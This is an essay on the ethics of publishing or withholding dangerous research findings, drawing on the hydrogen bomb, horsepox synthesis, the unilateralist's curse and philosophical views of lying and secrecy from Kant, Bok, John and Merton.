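A claim helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels. He came from computer security, where publishing flaws is normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Locks are much harder to fix than software, because somebody has to visit every building to change them.

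Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse still. It would have made India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities without helping either build better bunkers. But Shevlane and Dafoe note that basic knowledge of the bomb, such as the size of the explosion and the threat of fallout, would be useful for defence. Partial disclosure often gives defenders most of what they need, because they can protect themselves if they know what a weapon does, even if they don't know how to make it.

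In biology, it is often harder to tell whether a claim helps builders or defenders more. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice reported making a virus, related to smallpox, that killed vaccinated animals. Lewis and colleagues describe opposite reactions to the paper. Some experts thought it should never have been published because it suggested how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Others thought it was useful because it showed that vaccine alone might not be enough, which prompted work on drugs. The paper may have raised both *B* and *R*, but nobody has measured either.

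### What the model leaves out

Even a false claim can lead to serious programmes, as Ronald Richter's claim about fusion did. A false claim about a weapon could raise *B* while defenders spent money on the wrong danger, and the defenders might not believe the next warning.

Somebody who wants a cheaper drug or a better vaccine may also make something dangerous by accident. A bare feasibility claim can encourage such people, but one that explains the danger can stop them. The Australian government preferred publication in 2001 largely for this reason, since another group might have repeated the experiment without thinking about what it could produce.

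Disclosure is also irreversible, whereas a researcher who stays silent can usually speak later. This is a reason to wait if more information is coming, but a poor one if builders are making progress in the meantime. The model also omits any duty of honesty that holds regardless of the consequences.

### The hydrogen bomb

A claim can also change what people think they ought to build. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and others pressed the United States to urgently develop a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to set off fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. The scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission met that October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and all eight who attended opposed the programme. Six of them wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide".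 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had argued about the meaning of "remote" in 1939, signed a separate statement that called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but it reported that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Teller's design was clumsy, and in 1950 calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues suggested that it would fail. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a much better design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition.

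At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Robert Oppenheimer explained why he had stopped opposing work on the hydrogen bomb. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so people could also argue against having the bomb even if it was feasible. The 1951 design, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the question of what to do with the bomb once they had it.

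The physicist Hans Bethe similarly changed his position. He refused to join the project in 1949, later helped in the hope of proving the bomb impossible, and worked on it in earnest once the new design ended that hope.

The new design raised *p*, the chance of success, in the builder's calculation, *pV* > *C*. Oppenheimer's account suggests that *V*, the value of success, depends on *p*. Scientists who doubted that the bomb would work took the moral case against it seriously, but that case lost its force when success looked likely, even though the bomb was no less destructive. A feasibility claim could have the same effect on other reluctant builders.

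This evidence has weaknesses. Oppenheimer was defending himself against the suspicion that he had opposed the bomb out of disloyalty, so he had a reason to stress technical grounds over moral ones. The Korean War had also begun in the meantime. And the doubts did not stop President Truman, whose decision mattered most, from ordering work to continue in January 1950, when the design still looked poor.

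They restrained the Soviet Union even less. A group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov, had been working on the problem since 1948. The Americans tested their new design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one comparable to the American design in November 1955. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his circle would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way.

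Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, replied in a 1976 book that the United States could still safely have waited. It had plenty of powerful fission bombs and could have answered a Soviet test within a few years. York may have been right about American security, but even on his account someone would have built the hydrogen bomb. When several builders work independently, doubts among one group lower *B* very little.

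### The unilateralist's curse

The principle behind the 1951 hydrogen bomb design stayed secret until the late 1970s. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), all the governments that were thought to know the principle had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries get the bomb, but they thought secrecy let a small elite run nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

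The governments' agreement had no effect once a magazine could act alone. Suppose five researchers know a dangerous secret and disclosing it would be a mistake. Each decides independently and has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging that disclosure is wise. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 67 per cent. With ten researchers, it is about 89 per cent. In general, if *N* people each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance of disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

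None of the five researchers is selfish or reckless, and each is right four times out of five, but the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Real researchers are less independent than those in the example, because they read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistake would be only 20 per cent, so 67 per cent is too high an estimate for a close-knit field.

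By the same arithmetic, excessive silence is rare. If disclosure is wise and each of the five has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly keeping quiet, all five will do so only about once in 3,000 times. Sandberg uses this to support differential development, because a protective technology needs only one of several funders to recognise its value.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that researchers in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way they suggest is for the researchers to share their evidence and try to agree. This often helps, but telling colleagues about a hazard may itself be the disclosure the researchers are worried about.

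Researchers can also correct their own judgement without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who has overestimated it most. A researcher can likewise consider what it implies that everyone else who knows the secret has kept it. In one worked example, a lone researcher should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could act, the estimate should exceed 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, it should exceed one standard deviation.

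Few people can do such calculations about a real secret, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that researchers keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If the five researchers vote, they disclose only if at least three are wrong, which has about a 6 per cent chance of happening. Even letting the tallest person decide would reduce the chance of disclosure from 67 to 20 per cent, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that anyone would adopt that rule. Researchers who can't safely hold a vote can imagine how the vote would go and act on that result.

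In 1974 American researchers agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February and agreed on guidelines. But they were deciding for many people who had no say. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether everyone a decision affects should have a vote, including people who could never have carried it out.

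One objection is that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede the objection may be right, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, with a couple of dozen rabbits, to ruin large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues add that scientists once had strong reasons to conform, which limited the curse, but now win prizes for being first.

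Ellsberg is also a poor model for a researcher with a hazardous idea. He exposed what a government had been doing, and voters could respond to it. His documents might have embarrassed officials or harmed diplomacy, but nobody could have used them to build a weapon.

### Horsepox

David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta defended their horsepox synthesis, which became public in 2017, partly as proof that it could be done. *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) concluded that any virus could now probably be synthesized. Noyce and Evans said they were interested in a possibly safer smallpox vaccine.

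Noyce and Evans also wrote that "all attempts to oppose technological advances have failed over centuries", which Sandberg's examples contradict. They argued that talented scientists don't need their paper as a blueprint, and that the work takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. Both points may be true of the people they describe, but neither covers people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who have the training and facilities and would still save time by reading the paper.

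Experts disagreed about how much the horsepox synthesis paper would help someone make smallpox. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization on smallpox research, said it contained things "that I wouldn't know how to do". *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* quotes him and argues that the paper removed uncertainties for anyone trying to make smallpox, but acknowledges that some virologists saw no major technical advance in it. Volker Thiel, the academic editor who handled the paper, agreed with those virologists, and in *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018) he called the concern valid but saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return.

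The benefits were also in doubt. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the commercial case weaker. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) used the dispute as an example of how hard it is to predict what a discovery will lead to.

The experiment had little value as a warning, because specialists were already convinced and governments already kept stocks of smallpox vaccine in case the virus came back. If the work raised readiness only from 30 to 35 per cent, for example, an 8 per cent increase in the chance that someone would make smallpox would cancel the benefit. A demonstration meant to settle a dispute convinces everyone at once, so it helps most when the doubters are officials who have failed to prepare, and does most harm when they are potential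 builders who would otherwise not have tried.

The team told the World Health Organization about its research interests, took legal advice and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. But these agencies all belonged to one country, and a smallpox outbreak would spread to others. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. An author who can try several journals needs only one to accept a paper, whatever the others' reasons for rejecting it.

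*PLOS Pathogens*, a sister journal, later printed four opinions on the affair, from Noyce and Evans, Thiel, and two critics, Thomas Inglesby and Kevin Esvelt. *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduced them as "balanced and differing perspectives". Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberation, but it took place more than eight months after publication.

### Should open discussion be the default?

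Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, and Gregory Lewis, who led the paper on information hazards in biotechnology, debated this question online. Turchin wanted people to discuss possible catastrophes openly but keep the dangerous technical details out of print. He argued that an attacker needs to master only one method, while defenders need a full list of the dangers. If separate groups keep the risks they identify secret, nobody can compare those risks or decide which deserve money first.

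He also thought such discussion revealed little, because specialists have probably already had any idea that a non-specialist comes up with in a day. And so much hazardous biology is in print that one more general remark hardly matters. He advised anyone with a worrying new idea to check whether it was already public, ask a respected scientist in private, and avoid sensational titles.

Lewis strongly disagreed with this default. He pointed out that a typical criminal or terrorist is "no mastermind" and may miss what an expert finds obvious. He did not accept that so much dangerous information is already available that more makes no difference. He also denied that anyone can neatly separate general ideas from technical details, because the idea may be the hardest part to think of.

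Lewis's alternative was to tell only the people who can do something. In biology they are usually few and easy to identify, such as particular officials and academics, so public discussion adds little benefit and much more risk. He thought one scientist's opinion was too weak a check, partly because of the unilateralist's curse. He would pre-empt a more reckless person only if that person was about to speak, since a merely possible disclosure may be years away.

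One reader asked how he could win broad support for small-scale, independent supplies of food and power without mentioning the disasters they were meant for. He added that silence can have irreversible effects too. If someone had warned the designers of the programming language C about its security weaknesses and persuaded them to fix it early on, programmers would not now be stuck with so much insecure code. Lewis's plan might have worked then, because the designers were a small group, but it would not work now that the code is so widely used.

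Lewis has the better argument when there are few defenders and many unskilled potential attackers. Turchin's default suits dangers such as quantum code-breaking, where thousands of organisations must act. One approach can also follow the other. With mirror bacteria, scientists consulted specialists and governments privately before warning everyone else.

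## What honesty requires of a researcher

Turchin and Lewis argued over whom a researcher should tell about a danger, but not over whether the researcher may lie to everyone else. The expected-harm model can't settle whether lying is permissible, because it treats a false denial like any other way of influencing builders and defenders. Many moral philosophers think lying needs a much stronger justification than silence does.

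### The murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant took the strictest view, that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks whether our friend is hiding in our house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had raised this case as an objection to an unconditional duty of truthfulness. He thought we owe the truth only to people with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied in 1797, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, that the lie does the murderer no injustice but weakens everyone's trust in what people say, and contracts depend on that trust.

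Kant also argued from consequences. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, thinking this is a lie, but your friend has slipped out unnoticed. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant would hold you responsible, though he would not blame you for any outcome if you had answered honestly. An honest answer does not seem to excuse a speaker from harm that anyone could foresee. But Kant's claim that liars are responsible for the results of their lies applies well to a scientist who falsely denies that a weapon is feasible. If officials believe the scientist and leave a city undefended, good intentions do little to excuse the lie.

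Kant's ban also has limits. He was discussing statements that a person "cannot avoid", and he called truthfulness an unconditional duty "if he must speak at all". A researcher whom nobody has asked, or who can decline to answer, does not break this duty by keeping quiet for strategic reasons, but would break it with a false denial. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon quotes a remark Kant made elsewhere, that "every human being has his secrets" and cannot safely confide in everyone.

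The hard cases lie between lying and silence. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick reported that many people who condemned lying would still protect a secret by evading a question, or by giving an answer that threw the questioner "on a wrong scent". Others thought it mere formalism to allow one kind of deception and forbid another. Sidgwick found no real agreement on how far we must give other people true beliefs.

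### Bok's public test

In her 1978 book *Lying*, the philosopher Sissela Bok allowed exceptions to the rule against lying. As Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, she argued that we all benefit from living among people who mostly tell the truth, and that liars are free riders because they depend on that practice without supporting it. In her view, anyone tempted to lie should first look for a truthful alternative. If there isn't one, they should ask whether reasonable people with different outlooks would accept the lie if they knew about it, and consult some of them where possible. Bok wanted this check because liars easily persuade themselves that their cause is good, while the people they deceive seldom agree.

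A researcher can't consult many people about a hazardous idea without spreading it. But they can ask the general question of whether experts should ever falsely deny that a weapon is possible to discourage people from building it. Some members of the public might well say yes. Bok accepted that a democracy could openly agree in advance to certain deceptive practices, such as unmarked police cars. Those cars still work when everybody knows about them, because drivers slow down if any car might belong to the police. But a policy of false denial would stop working once people knew about it, because they would no longer believe the denials.

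Bok treated secrecy separately in her 1983 book *Secrets*, where she wrote that "whereas every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." Mahon disagrees. He argues that keeping a secret also needs a justification, though a weaker one, and thinks philosophers have confused secrecy with reticence, which is leaving out something that has no bearing on the conversation. A passenger who doesn't mention a tumour to a stranger on an aeroplane is only being reticent, but a parent who hides one from a son may be keeping a secret.

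Mahon's distinction is useful here because it depends on the setting. A biologist who believes that a new kind of pathogen is possible needs no excuse for not saying so at a dinner party, but needs a good reason to withhold that belief at a meeting on biological threats, where everyone has come to hear about such possibilities.

### Do results belong to everyone?

Scientists have a further reason to speak. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientific findings are a product of collaboration and belong to the community, while the discoverer keeps only the recognition. He considered secrecy the opposite of this norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Merton thought scientists were right to admire Cavendish's talent, but he considered Cavendish's modesty misplaced. Fermi had appealed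 to the same norm in 1939 when he objected to withholding results, but in 1942 he was building a reactor in secret.

Openness also lets other scientists check a result. Chubin (1985) points out that Merton thought openness essential to scientific integrity for this reason, but adds that by the 1980s scientists treated secrecy as negotiable. *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2012) still counts openness among the most important principles of science, but accepts secrecy for reasons that include credit, the privacy of research participants and national security. Merton's norm gives researchers good reason to show the evidence for whatever they publish, but less reason to publish a result whose main use would be to kill people, since the scientific community has little to gain from owning it.

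The philosopher Philip Kitcher went further in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), arguing that scientists might have a duty not to do some research. John Stuart Mill had defended free discussion partly because it helps people choose their own way of life. Kitcher replied that some research can damage that freedom for people who are already badly off, and that their interests may then come first. He was thinking of studies that look for inborn differences in ability between social groups. A prejudiced public would make too much of weak evidence for such differences and ignore evidence against them.

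The argument for restraint is easier to make about weapons, because they can take every choice away from their victims. But Kitcher opposed an official ban on the research he criticised, partly because many people would conclude that the authorities were suppressing an unwelcome truth. A scientist who refuses to discuss whether a weapon is possible may raise the same suspicion.

### Being honest and being effective

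Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who later published Crutzen's essay, described a different difficulty in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. Scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt. They also want to make the world safer, which takes public support, and journalists prefer dramatic statements with few qualifications. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, which he hoped meant "being both."

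Schneider's opponents often left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to him the view that scientists should consider stretching the truth, but Schneider had never said this. He answered in the American Physical Society's newsletter. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, backed by articles and books for readers who want the details. He also urged scientists to separate what might happen and how likely it is from what society should do about it, and to say when a probability is only their own judgement.

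Most of this advice suits a warning about a dangerous technology. A researcher can say in two sentences that something might work, that the chance is perhaps one in ten, and that it would be wise to prepare. Such a warning would have been more accurate than American claims in the 1990s that biological weapons were easy to make, and less useful to Zawahiri. The advice about supporting documents is harder to follow, because the details that would convince a skeptic may be the same ones someone would need to build the technology.

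In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He thinks the public has a mistaken picture of how science works, so seeing the real process can make people reject sound results. His main example is the climate scientists' emails leaked in 2009. In one, a scientist described using a trick "to hide the decline", which sounded like fraud to outsiders, although later investigations found none.

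John would sometimes let scientists play down uncertainty, or give a more precise figure than their evidence supports, when this leads people to a true belief. He calls this "well-leading". Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, repeats his example of a shepherd who has seen one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, so that the villagers will come and save the sheep. *Lying increases trust in science* gives John some support. It finds that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad, so lying may be the best way to look trustworthy. But it calls this a problem, and recommends teaching the public that science is fallible.

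Moore (2018) objects in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* that a scientist cannot tell an audience about well-leading without spoiling it, and that it works only on people who already trust the speaker. He finds the same habit among economists. The economist Dani Rodrik has said that his colleagues discuss their doubts about free trade in seminars but hide them from the public, so as never to "provide ammunition to the barbarians". Moore also thinks John overlooks how people judge experts. Few citizens could interpret a climate scientist's emails, but they can rely on journalists, parliamentary inquiries or campaign groups to do so. During the AIDS epidemic, activists learned enough to challenge the design of clinical trials, and Moore suggests that such criticism can improve the science.

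John condemns "wishful speaking", his term for when a scientist makes a claim without adequate evidence because it would be useful for people to believe it. He objects that this treats people's beliefs as tools. Figdor replies that the shepherd, however good his reasons, disrespects the villagers in the same way.

Even if John is right about the shepherd, his argument doesn't excuse a false denial. The villagers at least learn something true, that their sheep are in danger. A physicist who believes that a bomb is feasible and says it isn't engages in wishful speaking, leading people to a false belief because that belief would be useful.

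John also thinks that a scientist's silence deceives people when they expect the scientist to speak up. He imagines a senior epidemiologist who stays out of a public debate about a vaccine, knowing that people will take the silence to mean that researchers have shown the vaccine is safe. An unknown scientist who leaves a dull result unpublished doesn't deceive anyone. By this standard, strategic silence is honest only if people don't rely on the researcher to warn them.

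### Why silence leaks

An expert who never lies and likes to be helpful might tell reporters when they ask about a weapon the expert thinks is impossible, but say "no comment" about one that might work. Reporters will soon notice the pattern and take "no comment" to mean that the weapon might work. Knowing that someone has a secret often doesn't reveal what it is. But "can this be built?" has only two likely answers, so anyone who can tell which one the expert would hide can infer it from the expert's silence.

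Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is feasible, and trusts an expert's judgement completely. The expert always declines to say whether a technology is feasible when it is. How much the builder learns from a refusal depends on how often the expert also declines when the technology is not feasible. If *q* is the builder's first estimate (here 0.2) and *s* is the share of infeasible cases in which the expert declines, the builder's new estimate after a refusal is *q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

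| Share of harmless questions the expert declines | Builder's estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| All | 20% |

An occasional refusal for the sake of appearances therefore hides very little. To reveal nothing, the expert has to decline every question of this kind, including those with a reassuring answer.

The US Navy long had such a policy about its nuclear weapons. It would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried them, even if the ship carried none. In 1985 the destroyer USS *Buchanan* was due to visit New Zealand, whose government had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports. The Americans would not say whether the ship had any on board, so New Zealand turned it away. The Navy could have avoided such disputes by saying which ships had no nuclear weapons, but then each refusal to answer would have suggested that a ship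 did have them.

A researcher who adopts the same policy also loses the ability to calm a scare they know to be baseless. The policy can exclude questions that outsiders have already settled. A physicist can still say that perpetual motion machines don't work, because that tells nobody anything new. But the researcher has to decide which questions the policy covers before having anything to hide. If a virologist answers reporters' questions for ten years and then suddenly stops, the change suggests a secret, much as the absence of fission papers in American journals gave Flerov evidence of a secret project.

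Declining to say whether a dangerous technology is feasible works better when a whole profession does it, because a refusal then doesn't reveal who has a secret. This gives the policy a moral advantage over false denial under Kant's view that people should act only on principles everyone could follow. If every expert falsely denied feasibility, nobody would believe a denial.

A researcher can refuse one kind of question and remain sociable. In a lecture that Mahon quotes, Kant said that people who talk little usually keep secrets well, but that "better still are those who talk freely, but with prudence". A prudent talker always has another subject ready, while a listener may draw something out of a quiet person. An expert on pathogens can discuss vaccines, hospital capacity and the history of treaties at length, and still refuse to say which unbuilt weapons would work.

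### Who is asking

Honesty requires the least of a researcher whom nobody has asked. Neither Kant nor Bok would require someone to volunteer a dangerous belief. The researcher may still have a duty to warn if a warning could prevent harm, but that is a duty to protect people, not of honesty, and it disappears if the warning would do more harm than good.

Honesty requires scientists who have told the public that a technology is impossible to speak up if they change their minds, because silence would leave in place a false belief that they created. George Church once told a magazine that mirror pathogens couldn't infect us, and he later signed the public warning about them. When a full correction would be too dangerous, a scientist can at least withdraw the earlier statement. Even a withdrawal hints that the technology may be possible, which is a reason not to issue confident denials in the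 first place.

A researcher can easily and honestly decline a journalist's question by saying "I don't discuss whether unbuilt weapons would work", provided they treat all such questions alike. Calling a weapon science fiction while privately expecting somebody to build it is a lie or close to one. Choosing words that are literally true doesn't help much, because most readers can't be expected to notice what an expert has carefully left out. Misleading the journalist may not even keep the secret, since reporters normally look for a second source, as Figdor notes, and the next expert may answer freely.

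Governments have a better claim to an answer, since they can prepare defences without telling the public why. Their claim is strongest when the researcher has agreed to advise them on threats. Officials will assume such an adviser would mention anything serious, so silence deceives them in the way John describes. An adviser unwilling to answer should say so or resign, so that officials can ask somebody else. A researcher with no such role may refuse, and has good reason to if the government is likely to build the weapon itself.

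The temptation to lie is greatest in the fourth situation, reviewing a colleague's funding proposal. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a proposed organism could be made and would be dangerous. The simplest way to stop the project is to call it technically hopeless. Reviews are usually anonymous, so the applicant can't easily reply, and the funder will probably trust an expert's opinion. But the lie damages an innocent colleague's career and does little to protect the public. Another applicant may propose the same organism the next year with a better method, and the funder still won't have heard the reviewer's concern that it would be dangerous.

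An honest reviewer would write that the project may well succeed but that the funder shouldn't pay for it, and would explain as much about the danger as is safe. The funder can then consult specialists, apply the same objection to later proposals and allow the applicant to respond. If even a confidential review is too public, the reviewer can ask to speak to the official in charge. Declining to review the proposal is also honest, but the funder would learn nothing about the danger, and the next reviewer might miss it.

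### Can a false denial be right?

The best case for a false denial resembles Kant's example of the murderer at the door. Suppose that Heisenberg knew how little uranium a bomb would need, as Thomas Powers believes, and that Speer had asked him outright whether Germany could make one. Refusing to answer would have sounded like a yes, and a minister in a dictatorship at war would hardly have accepted that Heisenberg never discussed such things. A false "no" would have misled the potential builder without leaving any defender unprepared. Kant would still have condemned the lie, but it does well under Bok's test because Heisenberg would have had no safe and truthful alternative, and most people would have approved once they knew the facts.

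A public denial in peacetime is much harder to defend. Someone defending it might imagine a cheap way to make a terrible virus, with no vaccine expected and a few people who would use the method if they knew about it. Warning the public would inform those people, and silence might make them suspicious. If a respected biologist called the idea impossible, they might never try, and the lie would have saved millions of lives. Anyone who judges actions only by their consequences has to take this argument seriously.

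But people have to keep believing the denial for as long as the danger lasts. Suppose ten experts know the truth, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of contradicting the lie, by accident or on principle. The chance that none of them contradicts it within five years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Once the lie is exposed, builders learn that the virus is feasible and that leading scientists thought it important enough to lie about.

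While people believe the denial, it harms the defenders. Governments have no reason to develop a vaccine against a virus they think is impossible, and the loss of readiness may outweigh any reduction in the number of people trying to build it. Funders may cut research on detection, and may even pay for steps towards the virus because nobody thinks they are dangerous. Colleagues who give honest warnings will look like cranks. Smalley probably believed what he said about molecular assemblers, but denials like his still made the subject disreputable. A scientist who knew the denial was false would be using that stigma to punish other people for being right.

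The loss of trust would outlast the lie. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. A patient who knew this could take no comfort from a doctor's good news, even when it was true. Similarly, if the public learned that biologists deny dangers for safety's sake, no biologist could calm a baseless panic about a virus that is impossible. Silence is honest, but it can also reduce trust. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect others are withholding information "for their own good". Unlike a liar, a researcher who stays silent can reduce this suspicion by openly explaining the policy.

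Falsely denying that a dangerous technology is feasible is probably justifiable only when the person asking is likely to build it, refusing to answer would reveal that it is feasible, and no one defending against it will rely on the lie. Scientists speaking to the public almost never meet all three conditions.

### Wiener's refusal

After the Second World War, a scientist at a large aircraft company working on guided missiles asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener (1947) published his answer as *A Scientist Rebels* in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He acknowledged that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously wanted it. But he argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown providing it to be "not a necessarily innocent act", and he expected guided missiles to be useful only for killing foreign civilians. He refused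 to send the paper and said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener opposed official secrecy. He thought that wartime restrictions, if continued in peacetime, would make scientists irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that acting as "the censor of my own ideas" might sound arbitrary, but he would not accept censorship in which he took no part. He wrote that scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it.

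He also knew that his refusal would not stop the company, which could get the paper from the government with enough effort, and he called his protest *pro forma*. Fenwick (1947), writing in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, found the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought that some of Wiener's critics reasoned more consistently. If the purpose was to keep missiles from being built, they were right. But Wiener said he was glad to have the chance to raise the moral issue, and he sent the letter to other scientists so they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests.

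An open refusal like this deceives nobody, and others can judge the reasons for it. It suits a researcher who wants to withhold a method when everyone already knows that the technology is feasible. German rockets had hit London in 1944, so Wiener revealed nothing new by implying that missiles would work. For an idea that nobody else has had, a public refusal would be the worst kind of silence, because builders would learn from it where to look. Google's refusal to publish its quantum circuits had some of this effect, even though the general method of attack was already public.

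Wiener did not think refusal was enough. The next year, in his book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control, and that if the scrupulous ones tried, its development would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. He thought the best they could do was keep their own work as far as possible from war and exploitation, and make sure a large public understood where the technology was heading.
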